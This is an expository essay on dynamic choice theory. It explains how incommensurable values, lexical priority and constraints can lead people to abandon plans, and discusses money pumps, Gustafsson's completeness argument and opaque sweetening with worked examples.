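# Absolute and incommensurable values in sequential choice: why plans change and whether they can be made coherent

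## What makes a value absolute or incommensurable, and when is a plan dynamically inconsistent?

Dynamic choice theory, which belongs partly to ethics and partly to decision theory, studies decisions that an agent makes one after another. Its basic problem is that a series of choices can serve the agent's concerns badly even though each choice, taken alone, seems to serve them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces such series to several sources, including impatience, circular preferences and vague goals. Another source is a value that a person will not trade, or does not know how to trade, against anything else. Many people hold such values about human life, friendship, religious duty or the treatment of other persons. Someone who holds one can adopt a sensible plan and then discover, halfway through, that the same value now allows or requires a different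 course.

### Three ways to resist a trade-off

Most goods can be traded against each other at some rate. A commuter might accept a smaller home for a shorter journey, and an even smaller one for a much shorter journey. A value might not be tradable in this way because the agent cannot compare it with the other value, because it has priority over every amount of the other value, or because the agent is not permitted to sacrifice it even to secure more of it. Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for more than one of these cases, so each needs its own name.

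Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and an equally successful career as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one. A person who judges this way has incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equal.

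Lexical priority ranks one value above another so that no amount of the lower value makes up for any loss of the higher. The name comes from the dictionary, where second letters matter only between words that share a first letter. A parent who gives safety lexical priority when buying a child's car seat compares prices only among seats that are equally safe. James Griffin called this relation "trumping" and counted it as a form of incommensurability, along with a weaker relation in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Unlike the clarinettist, though, the parent always knows which seat is better.

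A constraint prohibits a type of act even when one such act would prevent more of the same type. *Value and Friendship* (2014) quotes an example from T. M. Scanlon, who wrote that a person would not show how much he valued friendship if he "betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones". Lexical priority for friendship would, if anything, recommend the betrayal, since several friendships contain more of the higher value than one. A constraint against betrayal forbids it, and would still forbid it if it were the only way to prevent two other betrayals.

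Scanlon used the example against the view that value only calls for promotion. *Value and Friendship* replies that a promoter of value can also condemn the betrayal. Suppose that friendship consists in caring about the good and bad things in a friend's life, that those things have more value from one's own standpoint than the same things in a stranger's life, and that the caring has less value than the things cared about. Then harming the friend for the sake of more friendships gives up the greater value for the lesser. If this reply works, refusing to betray a friend does not prove that someone holds a constraint. We would also need to know whether they would betray the friend to spare that same friend something worse.

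### Price and dignity

Priority and constraint both have a historical source in a distinction Immanuel Kant drew in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit and a lively imagination have what Kant called an affective price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Nothing is equivalent to a thing that has dignity, which Kant ascribed to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

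Kant placed dignity "infinitely far above all price", which sounds like lexical priority. Kriegel (2017), in *Dignity and the Phenomenology of Recognition-Respect*, takes this to mean that the least amount of dignity trumps any quantity of any other kind of value. Kant also held that one may never use a person merely as a means, which is worded as a constraint. For example, someone who makes a lying promise to get a loan uses the lender for an end that the lender cannot share. Hill (1994), in *Respect for Humanity*, concludes that dignity sets firm limits on what one human being may do to another, even in a good cause. Kriegel gives the example of a father who could manipulate his mother-in-law into paying for his son's music classes but deliberately refrains, for no further purpose such as staying in her favour. By refraining, he treats her as an end.

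Giving persons priority over things has different implications from a constraint against sacrificing them when a choice has persons on both sides. The constraint forbids sacrificing one person to save two, but priority over things does not settle whether one may do so. If dignity adds up across persons, it seems to favour the sacrifice.

There is also a reading on which dignity resists comparison altogether. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, builds it from two premises about a function v that gives every item a value:

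- Transcendence: for every person y and every possible thing x, v(y) ≥ v(x).
- Open-endedness: for every finite number κ, there could be a thing x with v(x) > κ.

If a person had some finite value, open-endedness would imply that some possible thing is worth more, which contradicts transcendence. So the value of a person is infinite. Walden then needs the further step that infinite values cannot be compared, which is hard to defend because Georg Cantor showed how to compare infinite sizes. Every person could have the value ℵ₀, the size of the set of natural numbers, and all would then be exactly equal in value. Two persons would also be worth no more than one, since ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀, which is a problem for anyone who thinks it better to rescue two people than one. Walden answers that the possible values of things also extend through the infinite numbers, so no number is high enough for a person.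 This answer depends on some peculiar valuers, such as an aesthete who values mathematical sets in proportion to their size. David Velleman reaches a similar conclusion with a less exotic argument, that comparing persons may be possible but is the wrong response to the kind of value they have.

### The small-improvement test

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The standard way to tell this apart from equality is to improve one option slightly and check whether it is now better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice gives the example of Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. Neither is better for her. A seven-day beach holiday is slightly better than a six-day one, but it is still not better than the course.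 If the six-day holiday and the course were equally good, anything better than the holiday would also be better than the course. The seven-day holiday is not, so the six-day holiday and the course are incommensurable.

The argument is valid, and its critics dispute the judgements it rests on. Donald Regan holds that, of any two items, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. On that view, Kay has failed to see which relation holds, as people easily do when a judgement involves many considerations. John Broome thinks the comparison is vague. If we rank beach holidays from dismal to magnificent, the painting course is better than those at the bottom and worse than those at the top. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that the holidays in between are better than the course.

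Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. They may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but their fields are too different to call them exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. These small steps are open to the same suspicion as those in the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to matter. Other critics accept the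 steps but dispute that parity is a fourth relation. Joshua Gert, for example, argues that it can be defined using the three familiar ones.

This dispute matters little for the study of plans. If Kay's options are on a par, a small improvement to one still doesn't decide between them, and that causes the trouble over time. Even a person who believes in a common measure may find it too hard to apply, and will then choose as if the options were incommensurable.

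### Trees, plans and three kinds of chooser

A decision tree is a diagram of choices in sequence. Each point of choice has one branch for every option available there. Some branches lead to an outcome, and others lead to another point of choice, often after the agent has learned something. A plan specifies what to do at every point of choice the agent may reach.

Suppose Kay decides in two steps. In January she can book the seven-day beach holiday or wait. If she waits, then in March she can take either the painting course or a six-day beach holiday. This decision tree contains three plans.

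| Plan | Outcome | Kay's judgement in January |
|---|---|---|
| Book now | Seven days at the beach | Acceptable |
| Wait, then take the course | Painting course | Acceptable |
| Wait, then take the holiday | Six days at the beach | Worse than booking now |

Say that Kay waits, with the course in mind. What happens next depends on the kind of chooser she is.

A naive chooser follows the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. If Kay is naive, she considers her options afresh in March. The six-day holiday is no worse than the course, so she may well take it and end up with the one outcome she ruled out in January.

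A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards. She first works out what she will do in March, then takes that as given when she decides in January. If she expects to take the holiday in March, she books it in January, because seven days are better than six. Kay has difficulty reasoning this way because her preferences do not settle what she will do in March.

A resolute chooser carries out the original plan because it was the plan. Resolute Kay takes the course.

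The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) favours sophisticated choice and finds resolute choice hard to make sense of. If an agent prefers, all things considered, to leave the plan, then sticking to it seems to contradict what it means to prefer something. If the agent cares about keeping commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. This objection has force when an agent prefers to leave the plan, but in March Kay has no preference for the holiday over the course. Her plan merely decides between two options that her values leave open. Michael Bratman defends a modest resoluteness of this sort, on which there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it.

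David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. The billionaire pays hours before the time for drinking, whether or not the person then drinks. Someone who knows that she will have no reason to drink can hardly form the intention. A resolute chooser can form it and collect the million. Gauthier and McClennen argue that it is then rational for her to drink the toxin, because she did well to adopt the plan. Many philosophers find that last claim incredible.

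### What dynamic inconsistency is

A plan is dynamically inconsistent when an agent's values favour it at the start but permit or require leaving it at a foreseen later point, although the agent's basic values have not changed. A plan counts as favoured here if no available plan is better, even if some are not worse, as in Kay's situation. Broome's story of Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice Isaac and may turn back at the foot of the mountain, has the same form. A money pump is a series of choices, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that can leave the agent with something worse than it could have had. Kay's tree is a very small money pump in which she loses a day at the beach.

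The clause about unchanged values excludes changes of taste. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he knows that their song will make him want to stay on their island for ever, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. He would abandon the plan because the song had changed his preferences. Kay, however, ranks the outcomes in March exactly as she did in January, and only her options have changed.

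Impatience is a separate cause of plan changes, since an agent with an absolute or incommensurable value may abandon its plan even if it is perfectly patient. In experiments, people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, then switch when the smaller one is near, because their preference depends on how near the rewards are. For example, a worker plans to save for retirement but, as each payday approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence. The usual remedy is an outside arrangement, such as automatic deposits with a penalty for withdrawal, that makes the indulgence less attractive.

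### The four axioms

Decision theorists usually judge preferences by four axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to found the theory of expected utility. In this theory, a lottery is any option whose outcome depends on known probabilities.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
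- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: the prospect of something better can always outweigh a small enough probability of something worse.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, it acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

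Incommensurable options put completeness in question. An economist who equates preference with choice can easily keep the axiom, since Kay must do something and whatever she does counts as her preference. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On that view, it is doubtful that a rational person must have a ranking for every pair of options, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Kay could also try to keep completeness by calling the course equal to both beach holidays. But this breaks transitivity, because the two holidays would then have to be equal to each other, and seven days are better than six. Someone with intransitive preferences can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he swaps a computer for one he prefers. If he starts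 with computer C and 100 dollars, then after three trades he has computer C and 97 dollars.

Lexical priority conflicts with continuity. Suppose someone would not accept any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. Let the status quo have a utility of 0, the ten dollars a small positive utility g, and death a utility of −M. With a probability p of death, the gamble has an expected utility of (1 − p)g − pM, which is positive whenever p is less than g/(g + M). That fraction is greater than zero for any finite M, so some risk is always worth taking, and no finite M can represent the refusal. Defenders of continuity reply that people who find the refusal reasonable would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small chance of death. This reply shows that few people give their own survival strict priority over money, but it doesn't settle whether someone could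 coherently do so, or could give such priority to another value.

Neither incompleteness nor lexical priority need violate independence. The best-known violation, which Maurice Allais described in 1953, involves only money. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer a lottery in which 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when the remaining tickets pay nothing. The second pair is the first pair with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so independence requires the same preference in both. Absolute values can conflict with independence once someone softens them with a risk threshold, a probability below which a chance of violating the value does not count, such as the "morally insignificant risk" of *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*.

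A constraint is harder to classify. If it forbids even a small chance of the prohibited act, whatever the gain, it conflicts with continuity just as lexical priority does. In cases without risk, it need not violate any of the four axioms, provided that the description of each outcome includes who did what, and when. "I betray a friend today" and "I betray two friends next year" are then different outcomes, and an agent may rank them as it likes. Decision theorists routinely redescribe outcomes in this way, but critics complain that doing so could excuse any violation of the axioms. The agent's ranking may also depend on the date, because next year the agent will give priority to avoiding a betrayal that year.

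Peter Hammond connected the axioms to planning. Assuming sophisticated choice, he showed that only an agent that maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by the standard rule of probability can be sure it will be able to carry out whichever plan looks best at the start of any tree. McClennen and Mark Machina reject the assumption of sophisticated choice. Teddy Seidenfeld proposes a subtler test of consistency over time than Hammond's, based on later points where the agent is indifferent between its best options. Theories that give up completeness or transitivity pass this test, but theories that give up independence alone fail it.

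## How can incommensurable options lead an agent away from its plan when nothing is uncertain?

An agent with incomplete preferences passes Seidenfeld's test but can still end up with an outcome it ranks below another it could have had. This happens in John Broome's story of Abraham, even though Abraham knows every outcome in advance.

### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice quotes the story from Broome's *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001). Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that these values are too different to weigh determinately against each other, so the two options are incommensurable. Abraham sets out, reconsiders at the foot of the mountain and turns back. There are three outcomes to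 compare:

- A: Abraham never sets out, and Isaac lives.
- B: Abraham sacrifices Isaac.
- A−: Abraham turns back at the foot of the mountain, and Isaac lives.

A− is worse than A, because the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son. But Isaac's life matters as much as it did at home, and the loss of trust is too small to make B better than A−. So A− and B are incommensurable too.

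Suppose a person may choose either of two options unless the other is better. At home, Abraham chooses between A and a journey that he intends to end in B. Since A is not better than B, he may set out. At the mountain, he chooses between B and A−. Since B is not better than A−, he may turn back. He then ends up with A−, although he could have had A.

Broome argues that Abraham's decision to make the sacrifice does not give him a reason to go through with it, because intentions are not reasons. If they were, someone with no reason for or against an act could make it the case that he ought to do it just by deciding to, which is implausible. Broome thought at the time that only a habit of mind keeps people like Abraham to their plans, since intentions tend to persist until we carry them out. He later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it, but this does little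 to keep Abraham to his plan because he has the whole journey to think.

### Did Abraham do anything wrong?

Broome has since changed his mind about whether both choices are permissible. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he retells the puzzle with a student Jean-Paul Sartre described, who in wartime France can either look after his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. One day the student has a reasonably safe way to travel, and he decides to stay. By the next day only a more dangerous way remains, and he takes it.

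Broome's solution builds on his view that such comparisons are vague. There are several acceptable ways to make the word "better" precise, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If the safe journey is better than staying on a given way, the student was wrong to refuse it. If not, staying is better than the dangerous journey, and he was wrong to leave. So it is definitely true that one of his decisions was impermissible, though there is usually no answer to which one.

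This is a verdict on the two decisions together, and it does not oblige the student to stay on the second day. If the safe journey was very nearly definitely better than staying, he might regret having stayed and see the dangerous journey as a way to correct his mistake, despite the danger. Broome finds nothing wrong with that, and denies that an earlier choice between incommensurable options necessarily limits a later one.

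### The money pump

The same pattern can arise through trade. Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a volume on incomparable values, imagines that she is about to drink a cup of hot tea when someone offers her coffee for it. The two are incomparable in taste, so she accepts. She then accepts a trade of the coffee for a cooler cup of tea, which is worse than the one she started with. Chang calls the victim of such trades a "merit pump", because repeated trades could remove most of what is good from a life. She uses the example to challenge philosophers who think that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. They need to explain, without an ad hoc rule, how practical reason prevents the loss.

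| | Abraham | Sartre's student | Tea drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never sets out | Travels safely | Hot tea |
| B | Sacrifices Isaac | Stays with his mother | Coffee |
| A− | Turns back | Travels dangerously | Cooler tea |

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the general form of the problem. An agent has A and can either keep it or give it up for a later choice between B and A−, where A− is certainly worse than A in one respect and otherwise the same. The agent must know about all of these choices in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Chang's tea drinker doesn't meet this condition, since the drinker has no warning of the cooler tea.

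The loss depends on A remaining incommensurable with B even after A is made slightly worse. Gustafsson points out that merely relabelling an expected-utility maximiser's indifference as a missing preference would not make the agent any easier to exploit.

### Losses that preferences force and losses they allow

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality permits the agent to go along at every step but does not require it at one or more of them.

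Circular preferences can produce a forcing pump. Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, could escape the simple series of trades by looking ahead, but Gustafsson describes a series that he cannot escape. Suppose Alex owns A. He can pay a dollar to keep it and end the bargaining. If he refuses, he can swap it for B. If he refuses again, he can either swap it for C or keep it for free. At the last step he would take C, because he prefers it to A. One step earlier he would take B, because he prefers it to C. So at the start he is choosing between B and A less a dollar, and he pays the dollar.

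Abraham's pump is non-forcing: his preferences allow him to turn back at the mountain, but they also allow him to go on and end up with B, which is no worse than A. This makes the pump a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may swap B for A and gain nothing. It also weakens the charge of irrationality. Unlike Alex, who cannot follow his preferences and keep his dollar, Abraham can avoid the loss without acting against any preference. If he does suffer it, his preferences only partly explain why, because the loss also depends on how he chose when he preferred neither option. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* accepts that incomplete preferences expose an agent to money pumps, but judges the argument against intransitive preferences to be more serious.

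Gustafsson does not think this settles the matter. An agent that makes both swaps has still paid for something it could have kept for free, even if nothing forced it to make them.

### What foresight excludes

An agent can avoid many money pumps by looking ahead, so we should ask what Abraham would do if he reasoned backwards from the mountain. His values do not determine whether he will sacrifice Isaac or turn back there, so what he should do at home depends on which he expects to do.

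If he is sure that he will turn back, setting out amounts to choosing A− over A, and foresight rules it out. If he is sure that he will go through with the sacrifice, setting out amounts to choosing B over A, which is permissible. If he has no idea which he will do, he has no single outcome to compare with staying at home, so he can't settle the choice by backward reasoning alone. Foresight therefore prevents him from setting out only if he expects to turn back. When he later has to choose whether to turn back, foresight doesn't prevent him from doing so, because there are no further choices to foresee.

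Gustafsson adds a rule of precaution that an agent should not give up A for a later choice between A− and another option unless she prefers that other option to A−. Giving up A without that preference could leave her with something worse than A and could not get her anything better. Following this rule, Abraham stays at home and Kay books her seven-day beach holiday in January. Both avoid a loss, but each gives up a plan that was no worse than the one they follow. Abraham cannot obey God, and Kay cannot take the painting course, if the only way to do so leaves a worse alternative open.

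Peter Hammond described a decision tree in which even precaution does not help. One travel agency sells Kay's seven-day holiday and a slightly shortened painting course, while another sells the full course and a six-day holiday. Kay can visit only one of them. At the first, she may buy the shortened course when she could have bought the full one at the second. At the second, she may buy the six-day holiday when she could have bought seven days at the first. Both agencies carry the same kind of risk, so precaution gives her no reason to avoid either. This pump is also non-forcing, because each agency sells something she could buy without loss.

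### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility, although for continuity he finds only something close to one. He takes completeness to require less than it might seem to. Kay does not need a ranking of every pair of options stored in her mind, only a disposition to arrive at one when she compares them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. His argument that she is irrational if she lacks this disposition has seven main premises:

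1. Small losses: if an agent's preferences leave two options unranked, then the options stay unranked after some slight worsening of either one.
2. No exploitation: it is irrational for an agent that knows the whole tree to make a series of choices in which it pays for something it could have kept for free.
3. Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
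4. Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.
5. Future choices: whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it will in fact do.
6. Backward reasoning: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
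7. Invulnerability: preferences are irrational if, in some possible tree, they would lead an otherwise rational agent into exploitation.

Gustafsson treats part of the small-losses premise as a stipulation. If any worsening, however slight, were enough to decide between the two options, we might as well call the agent indifferent. The substantive part is that a small loss to either option must leave the comparison undecided. His reason is that the agent is perplexed about how the options compare, and if that perplexity remains after a small loss to one option, it should also remain after a small loss to the other.

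The rule of precaution follows from premises 2 to 5. Suppose that Abraham sets out and then turns back. This series of choices is irrational by premise 2, so one of the choices must be irrational by premise 3. Turning back is not irrational, because at the mountain he can no longer have A, and A− is not worse than B. So setting out must be irrational. By premise 5, it cannot become rational merely because Abraham goes on to sacrifice Isaac, so it is irrational whatever he does at the mountain.

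Gustafsson then uses precaution to build a forcing pump. Suppose Kay already owns the seven-day holiday, and losing ten or twenty dollars would not settle her comparison between the holiday and the course. She knows she will receive up to four offers, and that the bargaining ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If Kay accepts | If Kay declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holiday, less $10 | Offer 2 |
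| 2 | Holiday, less $20 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Painting course | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Painting course, less $10 | Holiday, at no cost |

At offer 4 she might accept or decline. At offer 3, declining could therefore leave her with the course less ten dollars, and could not get her anything she prefers to the course, so precaution requires her to accept the course. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between the course and the holiday less twenty dollars, and she might pick either. At offer 1, declining could leave her with the holiday less twenty dollars, and could not get her anything she prefers to the holiday less ten. So she accepts, and pays ten dollars for a holiday she could have kept for free by declining every offer. If her preferences stay incomplete under such small differences in money, a longer series of offers can lead her to pay a large sum at the start.

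The argument depends on the rule of precaution, which applies even when there seems to be nothing to guard against. Suppose Kay always keeps what she has unless she prefers something else. If she knows this about herself, she can be certain that she would decline offer 4 and keep her holiday. The holiday is no worse than the course, yet the rule still forbids her to decline offer 3. Gustafsson replies that the derivation of the rule does not depend on any assumption about her beliefs. He suspects that the objection is appealing because it seems irrational for Kay to break her own rule at offer 4, a thought that conflicts with separability. The disagreement is therefore about separability, and his reply does not settle it, since a defender of incomplete preferences may well give up separability and let the options Kay has already rejected count in her later choices.

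Wlodek Rabinowicz instead rejects decomposition. In his counterexample, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A and A−, the other with B below both. Swapping A for B is acceptable on one ranking, and swapping B for A− is acceptable on the other, but the two swaps together leave the agent with A−, which is worse than A on both rankings. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the series has no practical use if no single choice in it is irrational, because the agent never reaches a choice at which the ban requires it to stop. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* goes further than Rabinowicz and denies that the series is any less rational than keeping A.

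Broome's appeal to vagueness raises a problem for another step in Gustafsson's argument. To show that Abraham was wrong to set out, Gustafsson must first show that turning back was permissible. But if it is vague whether B is better than A−, turning back is not definitely permissible, even for someone who ignores everything that happened before. One of Abraham's choices was still wrong, as decomposition requires, but it need not have been setting out. So someone who shares Broome's view can accept separability and still resist the rule of precaution.

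### Permission without a requirement

Incommensurability alone cannot require an agent to leave its plan when every outcome is certain. Suppose an agent adopts a plan because no available outcome is better than the one it leads to. As the agent carries out the plan, some outcomes drop out of reach, but no new ones appear. So as long as the agent's values stay the same, no remaining outcome is better than the planned one. Kay could therefore decline all four offers without passing up anything she preferred to her holiday, which means the requirement to pay comes from the rule of precaution rather than from her preferences.

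Complete and transitive preferences also protect an agent that leaves such a plan. If it switches to something no worse than the planned outcome, it still gets something at least as good as anything it could have had at the start. Incommensurability removes this protection, because an outcome can be no worse than the planned one and still be worse than one the agent has already given up. Abraham's values therefore permit him to turn back at a loss, although they never require him to.

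## What changes when the agent does not know which outcome it will get?

Abraham ended up with an outcome that was plainly worse than one he had given up. Under uncertainty, the loss can be harder to see, because an agent's choice can turn out no worse than the alternative, whatever happens, even though the plan the agent carried out looked worse at the start.

### Two closed boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes people whose lack of preference is "insensitive to mild sweetening". Kay is like this, since adding a day at the beach to the holiday does not make her prefer it to the painting course. To apply Hare's puzzle to her, suppose someone has a voucher for the holiday, a voucher for the course, and two closed boxes. A fair coin decides which voucher goes in which box, and the left box also gets a dollar. Kay knows all this but has not seen how the coin landed, and she can take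 only one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Holiday and $1 | Course and $1 |
| Right box | Course | Holiday |

The argument for taking the left box is that each box gives Kay an even chance of the holiday and an even chance of the course, and the left box also gives her a dollar. Hare adds that anything Kay can say in favour of the right box applies equally to the left, and the dollar is a further reason to take the left.

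But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds the holiday and a dollar, the right box holds the course, and Kay prefers neither. If it landed tails, the left box holds the course and a dollar, the right box holds the holiday, and again she prefers neither. So she can be certain that she does not prefer the left box's contents to the right's. It seems odd that she should have to prefer the left box merely because she can't see inside the boxes.

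In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody uses this conflict to prove that four principles are inconsistent if an agent may have incomplete preferences. A state is a way things might have turned out, such as the coin landing heads.

- Neutrality: if two options give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent must be indifferent between them.
- Strict dominance: if the agent prefers X's outcome to Y's in every state, it must prefer X to Y.
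- Sensitivity to sweetening: if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it must prefer X to Z.
- Never worse: if there is no state in which the agent prefers X's outcome to Y's, it does not have to prefer X to Y.

Before anyone adds the dollar to the left box, neutrality requires Kay to be indifferent between the two boxes. Strict dominance requires her to prefer the left box with the dollar to the left box without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires her to prefer the left box with the dollar to the right box, but the never-worse principle allows her not to.

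Hare cautiously holds that Kay must take the dollar. Wlodek Rabinowicz agrees, as does Ralf Bader in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield hold that she may take either box. Miriam Schoenfield agrees with them, because she thinks people care about getting things of value and that requiring Kay to take the dollar goes beyond this. Doody thinks that neither side can win by appealing to its favourite principle. People who accept neutrality believe that only outcomes and their chances matter, so to them it is irrelevant which good would be in which box if the coin landed heads. This matters a great deal to people who accept the never-worse principle, because they want Kay's attitude to the boxes to match how the actual contents compare.

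### Does Kay have to take the dollar?

The rule that favours the left box is called stochastic dominance. Under this rule, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome the first is more likely to do so. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the rule against the two main arguments for letting Kay take either box.

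One of these arguments is that Kay may defer to her better-informed self, who would not prefer the left box. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler pair of gambles. One gives Kay the holiday and a dollar on heads and just the holiday on tails, and the other does the reverse. Kay knows that she will not be indifferent between these gambles once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. So people cannot always adopt the attitudes of their better-informed selves, and we need an explanation of why Kay may do so when the attitude is a lack of preference.

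Schoenfield argues that the point of choosing well is to get outcomes we prefer, and that the left box cannot give Kay anything she prefers to what is in the right one. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Kay cares about more than which outcome is better overall. The holiday offers time with her children, and the course offers a skill. The left box gives her time with her children on heads, and the right box gives her the same on tails. The reverse is true of the skill. These advantages cancel out across the two states, leaving only the dollar. Kay also cannot treat a state in which she has no preference as a tie. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three gambles, which give the holiday and a dollar, the course, and the plain holiday in rotating order. Each gamble is better than the next in one state and unranked against it in the other two. If unranked states were ties, Kay would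 prefer each gamble to the next in a circle.

Their positive argument uses the sure-thing principle, which says that an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. It also assumes that chances work normally between outcomes that Kay can compare. A week in bed with flu is worse than either the holiday or the course in every respect she cares about. So she should be indifferent between "holiday on heads, flu on tails" and "flu on heads, holiday on tails", and likewise for the course and the flu. The next step uses three equally likely states.

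| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holiday | Course | Flu |
| 2 | Flu | Course | Holiday |
| 3 | Course | Flu | Holiday |
| 4 | Course | Holiday | Flu |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the flu and either the holiday or the course swap states. Kay should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between gambles 1 and 4. Gambles 1 and 4 both give her the flu in state 3, so she can ignore that state. In the remaining two states, both gambles give her an even chance of the holiday or the course, but with the states swapped. She must be indifferent between them, and adding a dollar to one makes it better than the other.

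Anyone who thinks that incommensurability should not affect ordinary reasoning about chances will find this argument hard to reject. If Kay may have a preference about which of two equally likely states brings the flu, very little of that reasoning is left. The argument has less force against someone who already rejects the sure-thing principle.

### A set of utility functions

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealisation, and it traces the usual alternative to work by Robert Aumann in 1962. This alternative replaces the agent's single utility function with a set of them, each a complete way of weighing the agent's values. The agent prefers X to Y if X has the higher expected utility on every function in the set, and is indifferent if the two are equal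 on every function. If X has the higher expected utility on some functions and Y on others, the agent has no preference.

Suppose that Kay's set contains three functions, and that a dollar adds 1 on each.

- Function 1 gives the holiday 10 and the course 20.
- Function 2 gives both 15.
- Function 3 gives the holiday 20 and the course 10.

Functions 1 and 3 disagree about which good is better, and a dollar is too little to change that. But on all three functions, the left box has an expected utility of 16 and the right box has 15, so Kay prefers the left box. Representing her preferences with a set of functions therefore commits her to taking the dollar.

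### When Kay sees the coin

Suppose Kay has taken the left box. She now learns how the coin landed and can swap her box for the right one. If it landed heads, she can keep the holiday and the dollar or swap them for the course. If tails, she can keep the course and the dollar or swap them for the holiday. She has no preference in either case, so she may swap in either.

She could have made any of four plans before seeing the coin. The last three columns give each plan's expected utility on the three functions.

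| Plan | Heads | Tails | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in both cases | Holiday and $1 | Course and $1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Swap only on heads | Course | Course and $1 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Swap only on tails | Holiday and $1 | Holiday | 10.5 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| Swap in both cases | Course | Holiday | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Three of these plans are acceptable at the start. Swapping only on heads guarantees Kay the course, and swapping only on tails guarantees her the holiday. Swapping in both cases is unacceptable, because it gives her the same chances as keeping the left box in both cases but always costs her a dollar. Yet an agent that is permitted to swap whichever way the coin lands can end up following that unacceptable plan. This is dynamic inconsistency of the permissive kind, like Abraham's.

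Unlike Abraham, Kay can't recognise her mistake just by remembering her past choices. No acceptable plan had Abraham turning back at the mountain, so he could have recognised that step as a mistake by remembering what he had given up. But each of Kay's swaps belongs to an acceptable plan. If the coin lands heads and she swaps, whether she has carried out a bad plan depends on what she would have done on tails, so she has to know what she had intended to do in that case.

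It also isn't obvious what she has lost. After a single toss she has the course when she could have had the holiday and a dollar, which is no better. Over many tosses the loss would be clear, because always swapping would get her about as many holidays and courses as never swapping, but no dollars. It would also be clear before the toss. If Kay expects to swap however the coin lands, she would rather pay fifty cents to prevent the offer, since an even chance of the two goods plus fifty cents is better than the same chance alone.

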